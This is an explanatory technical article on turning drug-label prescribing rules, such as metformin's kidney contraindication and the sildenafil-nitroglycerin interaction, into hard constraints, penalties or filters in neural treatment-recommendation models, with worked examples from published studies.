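# Building clinicians' prescribing rules into neural treatment-recommendation models as hard constraints

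## What a treatment-recommendation model does and what a prescribing rule asks of it

A treatment-recommendation model takes a patient's data and outputs one or more suggested treatments. Some published models output a dose of one drug, and others output a list of all the drugs a hospital patient should take. Researchers train these models on the records of past patients. Many of the models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit the records.

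Clinicians already have many rules about what not to prescribe. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, uses the word contraindication for a situation in which a drug is too unsafe to give. For example, metformin, a common diabetes drug, is contraindicated in patients whose kidneys filter less than 30 mL of blood plasma a minute. Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications*, extracted 4,676 contraindications from the official product information for the 688 most prescribed drugs in Germany. About 87% of them tie a drug to a diagnosis or other clinical condition, and most of the rest concern other drugs the patient takes. A prescribing rule applies the same kind of restriction to a model. If a certain condition holds for the patient, the model must not recommend any treatment in a given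 set.

### What the records hold and what they lack

Each record has a list of patient features *x*, such as age, weight and laboratory values, the treatment *t* that the patient received out of *K* options, and the outcome *y* that followed. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (Sun and Tsiourvas, 2023) treats smaller outcomes as better, so *y* might be 1 for a complication and 0 for none. Its medical example is warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. The features include age, weight, the reason for treatment and variants of two genes. The treatment options are a low, medium or high weekly dose, and *y* is 1 if the dose was wrong for the patient.

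A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. The outcome that would have followed a different treatment is called a counterfactual outcome. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025) illustrate the problem with a few invented patients in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*. In the version below, brackets mark the unobserved outcomes.

| Patient | Treated? | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated | Outcome in the record |
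|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Sick | (Sick) | Sick |
| 2 | No | (Healthy) | Sick | Sick |
| 3 | Yes | Healthy | (Sick) | Healthy |

Treatment did nothing for patient 1 and would have cured patient 2, yet both records read "sick". A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of a treatment, but, as *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* explains, no data can identify the difference between one patient's outcomes with and without treatment.

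The warfarin data are a rare exception, because physicians had found each patient's correct dose by adjusting it over time. Sun and Tsiourvas therefore knew which doses would have been wrong. To withhold this from the model, they assigned each patient a dose at random, with heavier patients more likely to get a high one, and kept only the outcome of that dose. They could then check the model's recommendations against the correct doses, which ordinary records don't allow.

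To estimate how a patient would have done on a high dose, a model has to rely on the outcomes of similar patients who took one. This works only under two assumptions.

One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. A confounder is anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example that people who carry cigarette lighters may have more strokes, but smoking explains both. In prescribing records the obvious confounder is how ill the patient was. Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou (2025), in *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning*, point out that healthier patients tend to receive lighter treatment and also to have better outcomes, which makes light treatment look better than it is. The model can compare patients who were equally ill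 if *x* includes severity, but it can't adjust for something doctors acted on that *x* leaves out, such as how frail a patient looked at the bedside. Sverdrup and colleagues call this assumption "fundamentally untestable" and leave it to people who know the clinical setting to judge whether it is credible.

For the confounders that *x* does include, Bertsimas and colleagues mostly use a correction known as doubly robust estimation. They first predict an outcome *ŷ* for every patient under every treatment. Where the patient really did receive the treatment, they add the prediction error, divided by the estimated probability *p* of receiving it:

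estimate = *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) / *p*

Suppose the predicted risk of a complication is 0.3, one in four patients like this gets the treatment, and this patient received it and had the complication. The estimate is 0.3 + 0.7/0.25 = 3.1. This isn't a valid risk for one person, but the corrections average out over many patients. Dividing by the probability of treatment gives extra weight to people who received a treatment that is unusual for patients like them. If that probability were 0.01, the estimate would be 70.3, and a single record could change the result substantially.

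The method doesn't work when the probability is zero, so it also needs the other assumption, overlap. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that some patients of each kind received each treatment. Sverdrup and colleagues give the example of suicidal patients who arrive at an emergency department with severe thought disturbance. If doctors hospitalised all of them, researchers could not tell from the records whether hospitalisation helped. Researchers can check for overlap, unlike confounding, by estimating the probabilities and looking for values near zero or one. A combination of patient type and treatment may also be missing by chance, because the dataset is small or the subgroup rare. Either way, the model has to extrapolate, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes as essentially "guessing".

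ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from intensive-care records, shows how much guessing there can be. It sorts patients into 713 states and offers 25 treatment options in each, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of them occur more than 20 times in the records, the benchmark's threshold for estimating what happens next. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two assumptions about the rest, and the records can't show which is closer to the truth. Under the first, a rarely given treatment behaves like the average of the common ones, and choosing treatments at random leads to 78% survival, about the same as the clinicians achieve. Under the second, every rarely given treatment counts as fatal, and random choice leads to 1% survival.

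If clinicians have always followed a prescribing rule, the data contain no records of the patients it covers receiving the forbidden treatment, so any prediction a model makes about that treatment for those patients is an extrapolation.

### Three kinds of output

Models differ in what they put out before a recommendation emerges, and the difference decides where a rule can act.

Some treatment-recommendation models predict an outcome for each treatment and recommend the treatment with the lowest predicted value. Sun and Tsiourvas's prescriptive ReLU network (P-ReLU) works this way. If it predicts a 0.45 chance of error for the low warfarin dose, 0.30 for the medium and 0.60 for the high, it recommends the medium dose.

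Other models output a probability for each treatment and recommend the one with the highest. The networks of Bertsimas and colleagues compute a raw score *z* for each treatment and pass the scores through the softmax function, which divides each treatment's exp(*z*) by the sum of exp(*z*) over all treatments, so the results are positive and add up to one. For an injured spleen, the outputs might be 0.6 for observation, 0.3 for blocking the bleeding vessel and 0.1 for removing the spleen. These numbers measure how strongly the network recommends each treatment, not the patient's chance of recovery.

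A third kind of model recommends a set of drugs together. In *From Scores to Safe Sets*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) start from a model that scores each of 151 drugs for a hospital patient. They then search for the set with the highest total score that stays within a limit on the number of interacting pairs. The selected sets average about 27 drugs. Taking the highest-scoring drugs one by one is risky because 1,425 pairs among the 151 have a flagged interaction.

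Reinforcement learning extends this to a sequence of decisions. Each treatment changes the patient's condition, and the model is trained to maximise the total reward over the course of treatment. In medicine, the model can learn only from past records for safety reasons, as *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) notes.

### The rule, and two ways to impose it

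Write *c*(*x*) for the condition, a test on the patient's recorded data that comes out true or false, and *B* for the barred set, the treatments that the rule forbids. When *c*(*x*) is true, the rule fires. If *π*(*x*) is the model's recommendation, the rule is:

if *c*(*x*) is true, then *π*(*x*) ∉ *B*

When the condition is false, the rule has no effect. For metformin, *c*(*x*) is "estimated filtration rate below 30" and *B* contains metformin.

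Sun and Tsiourvas instead write their rules by naming the treatments that remain allowed. Their warfarin rule is that a patient with a body mass index above 30 must get a medium or high dose, so in the notation above, *B* contains only the low dose. (The rule is a demonstration, which they derived from a finding that heavier patients need more warfarin on average, and no drug label contains it.) The two forms are equivalent because the model always recommends one of the *K* options, and every option is either in *B* or in the allowed set. The allowed set must contain at least one option, so if a rule could bar every drug on the list, the list should also have an option such as "no drug".

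When a model recommends a set of drugs, every drug in it must be in the allowed set. If two drugs interact and the patient already takes one, that fact is part of *x*, and the other drug goes into *B*. If the model instead proposes both at once, the rule has to apply to the pair, because neither drug is forbidden by itself.

A hard constraint is a rule that the model's output cannot break for any patient the rule applies to, whatever weights the model has learned. For example, a model might predict that a warfarin patient with a body mass index of 33 has a chance of error of 0.20 on the low dose, 0.35 on the medium and 0.70 on the high. Without a rule, the model recommends the low dose. If a hard constraint excludes the low dose at that body mass index, the model recommends the medium dose, and would do so even if the predicted chance of error for the low dose were 0.01.

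A penalty, or soft constraint, raises the score of a dose that breaks the rule, but a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh it. For the same patient, a penalty of 0.10 raises the low dose's score from 0.20 to 0.30, which is still the lowest, so the model still recommends it. A penalty of 0.20 raises the score to 0.40, and the model recommends the medium dose instead. But for another heavy patient, with predictions of 0.05 for the low dose and 0.35 for the medium, the same 0.20 penalty raises the low dose's score only to 0.25, and the model still recommends it.

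Developers usually apply the penalty during training, where it shapes the weights. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026), for example, describes a model whose penalty on drug interactions changes during training with the interaction rate of its own predictions. That feedback stops once the model is in use, and a model trained with a penalty can still recommend drugs that interact. When Kang, Lee and colleagues tested SafeDrug, an older model with an interaction penalty, on intensive-care records, 6.42% of the drug pairs it recommended were known interactions (*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, 2026).

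### Why a model does not pick up the rule by itself

A model trained on clinicians' records may not follow a rule that the clinicians have followed for years. The warfarin experiment is a small example. Heavier patients in the data were more likely to have received high doses, but the simplified network that Sun and Tsiourvas trained without the rule did not use body mass index, and its policy broke the rule for some patients. A network with more than five hidden units might have done better, but nothing in the training required it to follow the rule.

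A rule may also cover few patients. Kang and colleagues tested eleven models and sorted the drugs into four groups by how often they appeared in the training records. They measured F1, which combines the share of recommended drugs that were right with the share of right drugs that were recommended. F1 was between 58% and 73% for the most common group and between 2% and 16% for the rarest. They studied rare drugs, not rare patient conditions, but the cause they identify, too few examples to learn from, applies to both.

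Past prescribing also contains errors. *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* (Thomas, Glidewell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 primary-care studies. The share of patients with at least one prescription unsuited to their kidney function ranged from 0.6% to 49.1%, with a median of 24.9%. The studies used different guidelines and different formulas for kidney function, which accounts for some of the spread, and an unsuitable dose is not always a contraindication. Still, a model that learns to reproduce prescriptions will learn some of the mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' data, 8.26% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed together were known to interact, and the share was between 6.4% and 8.3% for the eleven trained models.

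A model that predicts outcomes instead of copying prescriptions still has the overlap problem. For patients the rule covers, its only outcomes under the barred treatment come from the few cases where doctors broke the rule. Doctors may have done so for patients they judged able to tolerate it, which can make the treatment look safe. Methods meant to keep a model close to the recorded treatments help only in part. Alif and colleagues tested one of them, batch-constrained Q-learning, on the sepsis benchmark. Without further restriction on its output, the resulting policy had a 13% chance of using at least one rarely given treatment during a patient's stay.

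When a prescribing rule applies to few patients, breaking it will hardly change average accuracy, the figure that developers watch most closely. Suppose a rule applies to 100 of 10,000 test patients and the model breaks it for 30 of them. Even if all 30 recommendations count as errors, accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The accuracy of Sun and Tsiourvas's full-size warfarin network varied more than that between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over ten runs.

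## Writing a prescribing rule that a network can execute

Before a network can enforce a rule, someone has to write it so that a computer can evaluate it for every patient. "Avoid metformin in severe kidney disease" doesn't specify which measurement, how low or how recent it has to be, or which pills contain metformin.

### From the drug label to code

The kidneys remove metformin from the body. If they work poorly, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a potentially fatal excess of lactic acid in the blood. US labels have barred metformin for some patients with kidney disease since its approval in 1995, but the test for deciding which patients has changed.

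The old test used creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The 2008 label for the original brand, FDA's *GLUCOPHAGE (metformin hydrochloride tablets)*, contraindicated the drug in men with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more, in women with a level of 1.4 or more, and in anyone with an abnormal result on another kidney test, creatinine clearance. According to The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, creatinine alone tends to underestimate kidney function in some groups, such as younger people and those with more muscle.

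The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) reviewed the evidence after two petitions and ordered new labels based on the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which combines creatinine with other information such as age and sex. Metformin is now contraindicated if the eGFR is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m². A current label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026), has the same threshold. The new rule allows metformin for a man with a creatinine level of 1.5 and an eGFR of 56, who couldn't have taken it under the old rule.

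The rule should state the unit for each threshold. The "1.73 m²" in the unit for eGFR means that the rate is scaled to a standard body surface area, but some records also contain an unscaled rate in mL/min. For a large man with a surface area of 2.2 m², an eGFR of 28 corresponds to 28 × 2.2 / 1.73 ≈ 36 mL/min, so a rule with a threshold of 30 would fire on only one of the two rates. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L, so on those values a test for "1.5 or more" would fire for everyone. The rule should also name the equation for eGFR, because different equations can put the same patient on different sides of 30.

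"Below 30" is a strict threshold, so a patient at exactly 30 may take metformin. The old creatinine limits included the cutoff itself, so a creatinine of exactly 1.5 ruled the drug out. If a laboratory rounds eGFR to whole numbers, 29.6 appears as 30 and the rule doesn't fire.

The metformin label requires an eGFR before a patient starts the drug and at least once a year afterwards, with more frequent tests for patients at higher risk, such as the elderly. It sets no expiry date for a result, but the yearly test makes 365 days the longest limit that the label supports. Kidney function can change within days in a hospital patient, so a hospital would need a much shorter limit, which its clinicians should choose. An eGFR below 30 should probably keep the rule active, even past the limit, until a new test replaces it. Otherwise the rule could stop firing just because nobody had retested the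 patient.

The barred set has to include every product that contains metformin. The FDA's 2016 list has 21 brands, of which five contain metformin alone and 16 combine it with another diabetes drug. Searching by active ingredient is safer than relying on these brand names, because names such as Kazano and Synjardy don't show that the product contains metformin, and the list leaves out generic versions and anything approved later. The label file from A-S Medication Solutions has a code for metformin itself, separate from the codes for its hydrochloride salt and for the particular tablet.

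With these decisions made, the rule is short enough to write in a few lines of Python:

```python
METFORMIN = "9100L32L2N"     # code for metformin in US label files
MAX_AGE_DAYS = 365           # clinicians choose this limit

def kidney_rule(egfr, age_days):     # egfr in mL/min/1.73 m²
    if egfr is None:
        return "unknown"
    if egfr < 30:
        return "fires"
    if age_days > MAX_AGE_DAYS:
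        return "unknown"
    return "does not fire"

barred = [p for p in products if METFORMIN in p.active_substances]
```

The model's treatment options must be at least as specific as the rule. If one of the options is "an oral diabetes drug", the developer can't bar metformin without barring every other oral diabetes drug in that option too.

### "And", "or" and non-linear conditions

Sun and Tsiourvas write the rules for their P-ReLU network in a standard form:

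if *Ax* > *b*, then assign a treatment in *T*

Here *T* is the allowed set. Each row of the matrix *A* and the matching entry of *b* define a linear test of whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. The rule applies only if every test passes. A few extra neurons with fixed weights carry out the tests inside the network.

The form accepts only "greater than", so "eGFR < 30" becomes "−eGFR > −30". It also accepts only strict thresholds. If a laboratory reports creatinine to one decimal place, "1.5 or more" becomes "greater than 1.45". Because a test can combine features, one line can express the old limits for both sexes:

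creatinine + 0.1 × female > 1.45

where "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. A woman with a creatinine level of 1.4 scores 1.5 and the test is true, while a man with the same level scores 1.4 and it is false.

The label's instructions on medical scans need both "and" and "or". Some X-ray procedures use an injected iodine dye that can suddenly impair the kidneys. Patients should stop metformin for such a scan if their eGFR is between 30 and 60, if they have a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure, or if the dye will go into an artery. The combination of a scan and a reduced eGFR needs two tests:

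−eGFR > −60

scan > 0.5

For a patient with an eGFR of 52 and a planned scan, −52 > −60 and 1 > 0.5, so the rule fires. Without a scan, the second line becomes 0 > 0.5, which is false, so the rule doesn't fire. The rule doesn't need to test for the lower limit of 30 because the main kidney rule already bars metformin below it.

To express "or", the developer writes a separate rule for each alternative and gives them all the same barred set. The scan instruction becomes five rules that each bar metformin: scan and reduced eGFR, scan and liver disease, scan and alcoholism, scan and heart failure, and dye into an artery. Sun and Tsiourvas's network can hold any finite number of rules. When several fire together, the model can recommend only treatments that all of them allow, and in some cases there may be none.

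This instruction also depends on time. Patients should restart metformin only when a test done 48 hours after the scan shows that their kidney function is stable. The "scan" feature therefore has to stay at 1 from the day of the scan until that result arrives.

Some conditions are not linear in the recorded features. A limit on body mass index, for example, depends on weight divided by the square of height. Sun and Tsiourvas solve this by calculating the non-linear quantity first and adding it to *x* as a new feature. Their example is the condition height² + log(weight) + height × weight > *b*, which becomes linear once height², log(weight) and height × weight are inputs. The eGFR is already such a feature, since a non-linear formula produces it from creatinine and other data. A developer can also add a diagnosis as a feature that is 1 if the record contains it and 0 if not.

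Developers often rescale features before training, and then they have to rescale the thresholds too. If the average eGFR in the data is 75 and the standard deviation is 20, a threshold of 30 becomes (30 − 75) / 20 = −2.25. A developer who left the threshold at 30 would bar metformin for every patient, because all the rescaled values would be far below 30.

### Missing values

The form *Ax* > *b* has no answer for a patient without a recent eGFR. The developer has to choose one of three policies. Suppose the model would otherwise recommend metformin for such a patient:

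| If the value is missing | Result for this patient | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the rule as firing | The model recommends another drug | A patient with healthy kidneys misses out on a suitable drug |
| Treat the rule as not firing | The model recommends metformin | A patient with an eGFR of 22 gets a contraindicated drug |
| Withhold the recommendation | The clinician orders a blood test | Treatment starts later and staff have more work |

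Software can make this choice without the developer noticing. In PyTorch, the library Sun and Tsiourvas used, comparing a missing number with a threshold returns false, so the rule doesn't fire. Filling the gap with the average eGFR usually has the same effect, because the average is well above 30. Sun and Tsiourvas avoided the problem by excluding patients with missing values, which left 4,416 of the 5,701 patients in the warfarin data, but a model in use can't exclude patients this way.

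Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured the drawbacks of each policy in a safety filter for mental-health chatbots. A language model answers 15 factual questions about each conversation, such as whether the user shows signs of a crisis. It can also answer that it can't determine a fact. A text search answers one more question, and fixed rules then determine whether to block the chatbot's reply.

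Lyu and colleagues compared the policies on 500 health-related prompts that most of a panel of other safety models had judged harmless. When the filter assumed the more cautious answer for every undetermined fact, it blocked 80 replies and added a referral to a professional to another 364. When it treated those facts as not firing, it blocked 24 and added a referral to 5. A policy that sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a human would have sent 431 of the 500. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the cautious policy catches crises that the others would miss. The clinicians involved kept it after seeing how often it intervened on harmless prompts.

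Metformin's label requires an eGFR before patients start the drug, so a model shouldn't recommend starting it without one. Treating the rule as firing when the eGFR is missing prevents that, although the clinician should be able to see that the missing test is the reason. If a patient already takes metformin and had a normal result 13 months ago, treating the rule as firing would stop a drug that may be working well, when the patient only needs an overdue blood test. It seems better in that case to withhold the recommendation until the result arrives.

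### Contraindications and cautions

US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define contraindications as situations in which "the risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit". That is also what a hard constraint assumes, since no predicted benefit can change its result. Most other warnings on a label leave the decision to the clinician. The metformin label has several levels:

| Wording on the label | Patients | Suitable form in a model |
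|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated | eGFR below 30, metabolic acidosis, or hypersensitivity to metformin | Hard constraint |
| Starting not recommended | eGFR between 30 and 45, not yet taking metformin | Hard constraint only if clinicians would allow no exceptions |
| Assess benefit and risk | Already taking metformin, eGFR now between 30 and 45 | Warning to the clinician |
| Consider more frequent monitoring | Also taking topiramate or a similar drug | Warning to the clinician |

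The middle rows cover patients with the same kidney function and differ in whether those patients already take metformin, so the model needs current medication as a feature. A rule based only on eGFR would either let too many patients start the drug or take it away from patients who were doing well on it.

Liver disease is harder to classify. The label advises avoiding metformin in patients with evidence of liver disease, which sounds absolute, but doesn't list it as a contraindication. A developer shouldn't decide this alone, and the clinicians may want an exception for mild disease.

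The 2016 revision of metformin's label is a reason not to turn every caution into a hard constraint. The FDA concluded that patients with mildly impaired kidneys, and some with moderately impaired kidneys, could take metformin safely. A hard constraint based on the old label would deny all of them the drug. Penalties and warnings suit cautions better because they leave room for exceptions.

### Drug interactions

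None of the interactions on the metformin label is a contraindication. A stricter rule applies to sildenafil (Viagra) and nitroglycerin, a heart drug, which doctors must not combine because together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

For a patient who already takes nitroglycerin and will continue, the rule's condition is "nitroglycerin > 0.5", where the feature is 1 for current users. When the condition is met, sildenafil goes into the barred set.

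If the model is choosing both drugs now, the rule has to restrict the whole set. Let *s* be 1 for each drug in the recommended set and 0 for every other drug. Then:

*s*(sildenafil) + *s*(nitroglycerin) ≤ 1

The model may recommend either drug or neither, but not both. The formula doesn't determine which one to leave out. A model that searches for the set of drugs with the highest total score, like that of Agarwal and colleagues, would normally leave out the drug whose removal lowers that score less.

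P-ReLU chooses one treatment from a list, so it can handle such a rule only if every combination of drugs is a separate option. Three drugs have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and the developer could bar those that contain both drugs named in the rule. But the 151 drugs in Agarwal and colleagues' data would require more than 10⁴⁵ options.

Developers also need to know whether the model's output adds to the patient's current drugs or replaces them. If it replaces them, the model could stop the nitroglycerin and recommend sildenafil. A rule that bars sildenafil because of current nitroglycerin use would exclude this acceptable list, so the rule should instead forbid lists that contain both drugs. The nitroglycerin still has to clear the body before the patient takes sildenafil, so the record should include the time of the last nitroglycerin dose.

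### Who defines the rule

Lyu and colleagues used published guidelines to draft four checks for the chatbot filter, which two clinicians then corrected and finalised. A reply to someone in crisis must include an emergency number, and a reply to someone in at least moderate difficulty must suggest professional help. No reply may give instructions for taking a named medication, and no reply may encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

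The clinicians independently marked which checks were relevant to each of 94 user messages, to find out where the checks were unclear. The table shows how well they agreed, including Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Check | Same answer (of 94) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 80 | 0.59 |
| Professional help | 76 | 0.50 |
| Medication instructions | 93 | 0.88 |
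| Encouraging harm | 85 | 0.72 |

The medication figure rests on only five positive cases, so it is less certain than it looks. Agreement was lowest on the checks that depend on the severity of the person's condition. On a five-level severity scale, the clinicians chose the same level for 59 messages and were within one level of each other for 89. They mostly saw the same problem but drew the boundary between levels in different places.

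Some disagreements came from the wording. The emergency-number check covered harm to oneself, but it was unclear whether that included self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician decided in writing that it included such self-injury but not disordered eating. This decision changed the outcome for 5 of 294 conversations when the facts about each were held fixed.

Changing the inputs had a much larger effect. When the team revised the rules, they also reworded the questions for the language model, and the share of blocked replies on the 500 prompts rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the old answers would have changed only one outcome. Most of the increase came from the reworded questions, which left more facts undetermined. Similarly, a hospital that switches to a different eGFR equation could change which patients a metformin rule covers without editing the rule.

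The clinicians were doctoral trainees in clinical psychology and belonged to the research team. For 52 of the 94 messages, the final label was the one chosen by the more experienced clinician, who also settled the open questions about the rules. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as a broad clinical consensus. The checks also concern chatbot replies rather than drugs.

Their procedure would still work for prescribing rules. Two or more clinicians could review the same patient records, including some close to the threshold, and decide independently whether the rule should fire. They should rarely disagree about an eGFR below 30, except when values are old or missing. They are more likely to differ on conditions such as "metabolic acidosis" or "liver disease", where someone has to choose which diagnosis codes and laboratory results count. Most of the contraindications that Schechner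 and colleagues extracted are of this kind.

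## Choosing between a penalty, an output filter and a built-in constraint

Once clinicians have agreed on a rule, the developer must decide how it will affect the model's recommendations. A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend a barred treatment but leaves the treatment available. An output filter is a separate step that removes barred treatments from the model's options or from its answer. A built-in constraint removes them inside the network. Some recent systems use softer methods, such as turning each rule into a score that is weighed against the network's own scores, or writing the rules into a language model's instructions.

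Of the three methods, only an output filter or a built-in constraint can guarantee that the system never recommends a barred treatment. That guarantee covers only the rule as coded and the data as recorded. None of the three methods will correct for a wrong eGFR in the record.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty changes the recommendation only if it is larger than the gap in predicted risk between the barred drug and the best allowed drug. For patient A in the table below, these risks are 0.10 and 0.25, so the gap is 0.15. A penalty of 0.10 raises the barred drug's score to 0.20, which is still below 0.25, so the model still recommends it. A penalty of 0.20 raises the score to 0.30, so the model recommends the allowed drug instead.

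Other patients have other gaps:

| Patient | Risk on barred drug | Risk on best allowed drug | Gap | Choice with penalty of 0.10 | Choice with penalty of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Barred drug | Allowed drug |
| B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 | Allowed drug | Allowed drug |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Barred drug | Barred drug |

A developer could raise the penalty until the model obeyed the rule for every patient in the test data, but the next patient might have a wider gap between the predictions for prohibited and permitted treatments. If every prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a penalty above 1 always enforces the rule and is in effect a hard constraint. This is the idea behind the big-M method.

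Wide gaps are also suspect. The 0.05 predicted for patient C, for example, is largely an extrapolation. A moderate penalty fails when the model predicts an exceptionally good outcome for the barred drug, and the prediction may be that good because it is wrong.

For a caution, the size of the penalty determines which exceptions the model makes. A penalty of 0.10 means the clinicians would accept the drug if it lowered the predicted risk by more than 10 percentage points. They can discuss whether that threshold is right, and a developer can show them which past patients would have qualified for an exception.

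All of this assumes that the system adds the penalty when it chooses a treatment. More commonly, the penalty acts only during training. In that case, there is no penalty to compare with a gap when the system chooses, and the only way to find out how often the model breaks the rule is to test it.

### Penalties on drug interactions

Several later studies use the model from *SafeDrug* (2021) as a baseline. SafeDrug gives each drug a probability and recommends the drugs whose probabilities are high enough. During training, it multiplies the probabilities of each pair of drugs with a known interaction and adds up the products. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.72, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 contributes only 0.09. The sum is the interaction loss, and training minimises a combination of two losses:

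total loss = β × prediction loss + (1 − β) × interaction loss

The prediction loss measures how far the model's list is from what the doctors prescribed. The weight β depends on the list's interaction rate, the share of its drug pairs that are known to interact. If the rate is at or below a preset target, β is 1 and the interaction loss has no effect. Above the target,

β = 1 − (rate − target) / *k*

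with a minimum of 0. PyHealth, an open-source software library that includes SafeDrug, has a default target of 0.08 and a default *k* of 0.05. With these settings, a list with an interaction rate of 0.10 has a β of 0.6, so the interaction loss gets 40% of the weight. At a rate of 0.13 or more, β is 0 and the training step tries only to reduce interactions.

This design controls an average and doesn't rule out any particular pair. A list of 20 drugs contains 190 pairs. If sildenafil and nitroglycerin were the only interacting pair, the rate would be about 0.5%, far below the target, so the interaction loss wouldn't discourage the combination.

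In its original evaluation, SafeDrug reduced the interaction rate by 19.43% relative to earlier models and improved Jaccard similarity by 2.88%. Jaccard similarity compares two lists by dividing the number of drugs on both by the number on either, so identical lists score 1.

More recent measurements confirm that SafeDrug recommends fewer interacting drug pairs than GAMENet, a 2019 model that combines the patient's history with a graph of known interactions. In *HiRef*, Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared both models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of hospital records. Kang and colleagues also tested both. The table includes logistic regression, a simple statistical model that is given no information about interactions.

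| Source of the drug lists | Chok and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Chok and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Kang and colleagues, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 6.24% | 6.59% | 6.42% |
| GAMENet | 7.90% | 7.73% | 7.69% |
| Logistic regression | 7.50% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| Doctors' prescriptions | | | 8.26% |

GAMENet's interaction graph made little or no difference on MIMIC-III, where logistic regression did about as well. SafeDrug's penalty lowered the interaction rate, but its gain in accuracy is less certain. In Chok and colleagues' comparison, SafeDrug's lists matched the doctors' lists less well than GAMENet's did on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Kang and colleagues found the same on MIMIC-III but the opposite on MIMIC-IV.

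SafeDrug's interaction rate is also lower than the doctors' (6.42% versus 8.26%), but the relative difference is smaller when counted in interacting pairs, because SafeDrug's lists are longer. In Kang and colleagues' test, its lists averaged 21.7 drugs and the doctors' averaged 19.6. At those lengths, SafeDrug's list would contain about 14 interacting pairs and the doctors' about 15.

Most of the fifteen interacting pairs in a typical prescription are probably not contraindications, as Chok and colleagues explain. The interaction rates come from TWOSIDES, a database that flags a pair of drugs when reports of side effects show a statistical association, and many of the flagged pairs are common in real prescriptions. When Chok and colleagues counted only the flagged pairs that no doctor had prescribed in the test data, SafeDrug's rate on MIMIC-III fell from 6.24% to 0.012%. They left the usual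 rate out of their main results because they considered it too unreliable as a safety measure.

A hard constraint on every drug pair in TWOSIDES would forbid much of ordinary hospital practice. A penalty is a reasonable way to use this data. The few combinations that doctors must never prescribe, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, need a separate list and a hard constraint.

An interaction penalty also does not enforce rules that depend on the patient's condition. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old with heart failure, diabetes and an eGFR of 38. SafeDrug recommended 24 drugs for this patient, including metformin, whose label advises against starting it at that eGFR, and ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys further. SafeDrug's list included five of the eight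 drugs in the reference prescription.

### Rules as weighted votes

Another approach keeps the rules in use after training but limits each one's influence. *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

One of Delphi's example rules recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Delphi doesn't treat "low" and "high" as true or false. It calculates how well the patient fits each description with the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a patient with a mean blood pressure of 55 mmHg and a lactate level of 3.8 mmol/L, the calculation is:

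- low blood pressure: σ((65 − 55) / 5) ≈ 0.9
- high lactate: σ((3.8 − 2.5) / 2) ≈ 0.7
- both: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- support for the dose: 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504

Tao and colleagues round the first two values up. Without rounding, the support is 0.46. The 0.8 in the last line is the rule's confidence weight, a number between 0 and 1 that Delphi adjusts during training. A gate then combines the support from the rules with the neural network's score for each dose to determine the recommendation.

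Some of the rules come from clinical guidelines. The others come from a network that Tao and colleagues had already trained on past treatment, and describe patterns it associated with good outcomes. The calculation treats both kinds as support for a dose.

This suits a rule about which of several acceptable doses to prefer, but it suits a contraindication poorly. Suppose a developer wrote the metformin rule this way, with a curve centred on an eGFR of 30, a width of 5 and a weight of 0.8. The rule would count σ(0.2) × 0.8 ≈ 0.44 against metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 29, and 0.36 for a patient with an eGFR of 31. It would be almost as strong for the second patient, who can take metformin under the label, as for the first, who can't. A high enough score from the network could outweigh it in both cases. Training could also reduce the weight if the records contained many patients who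 broke the rule and did well.

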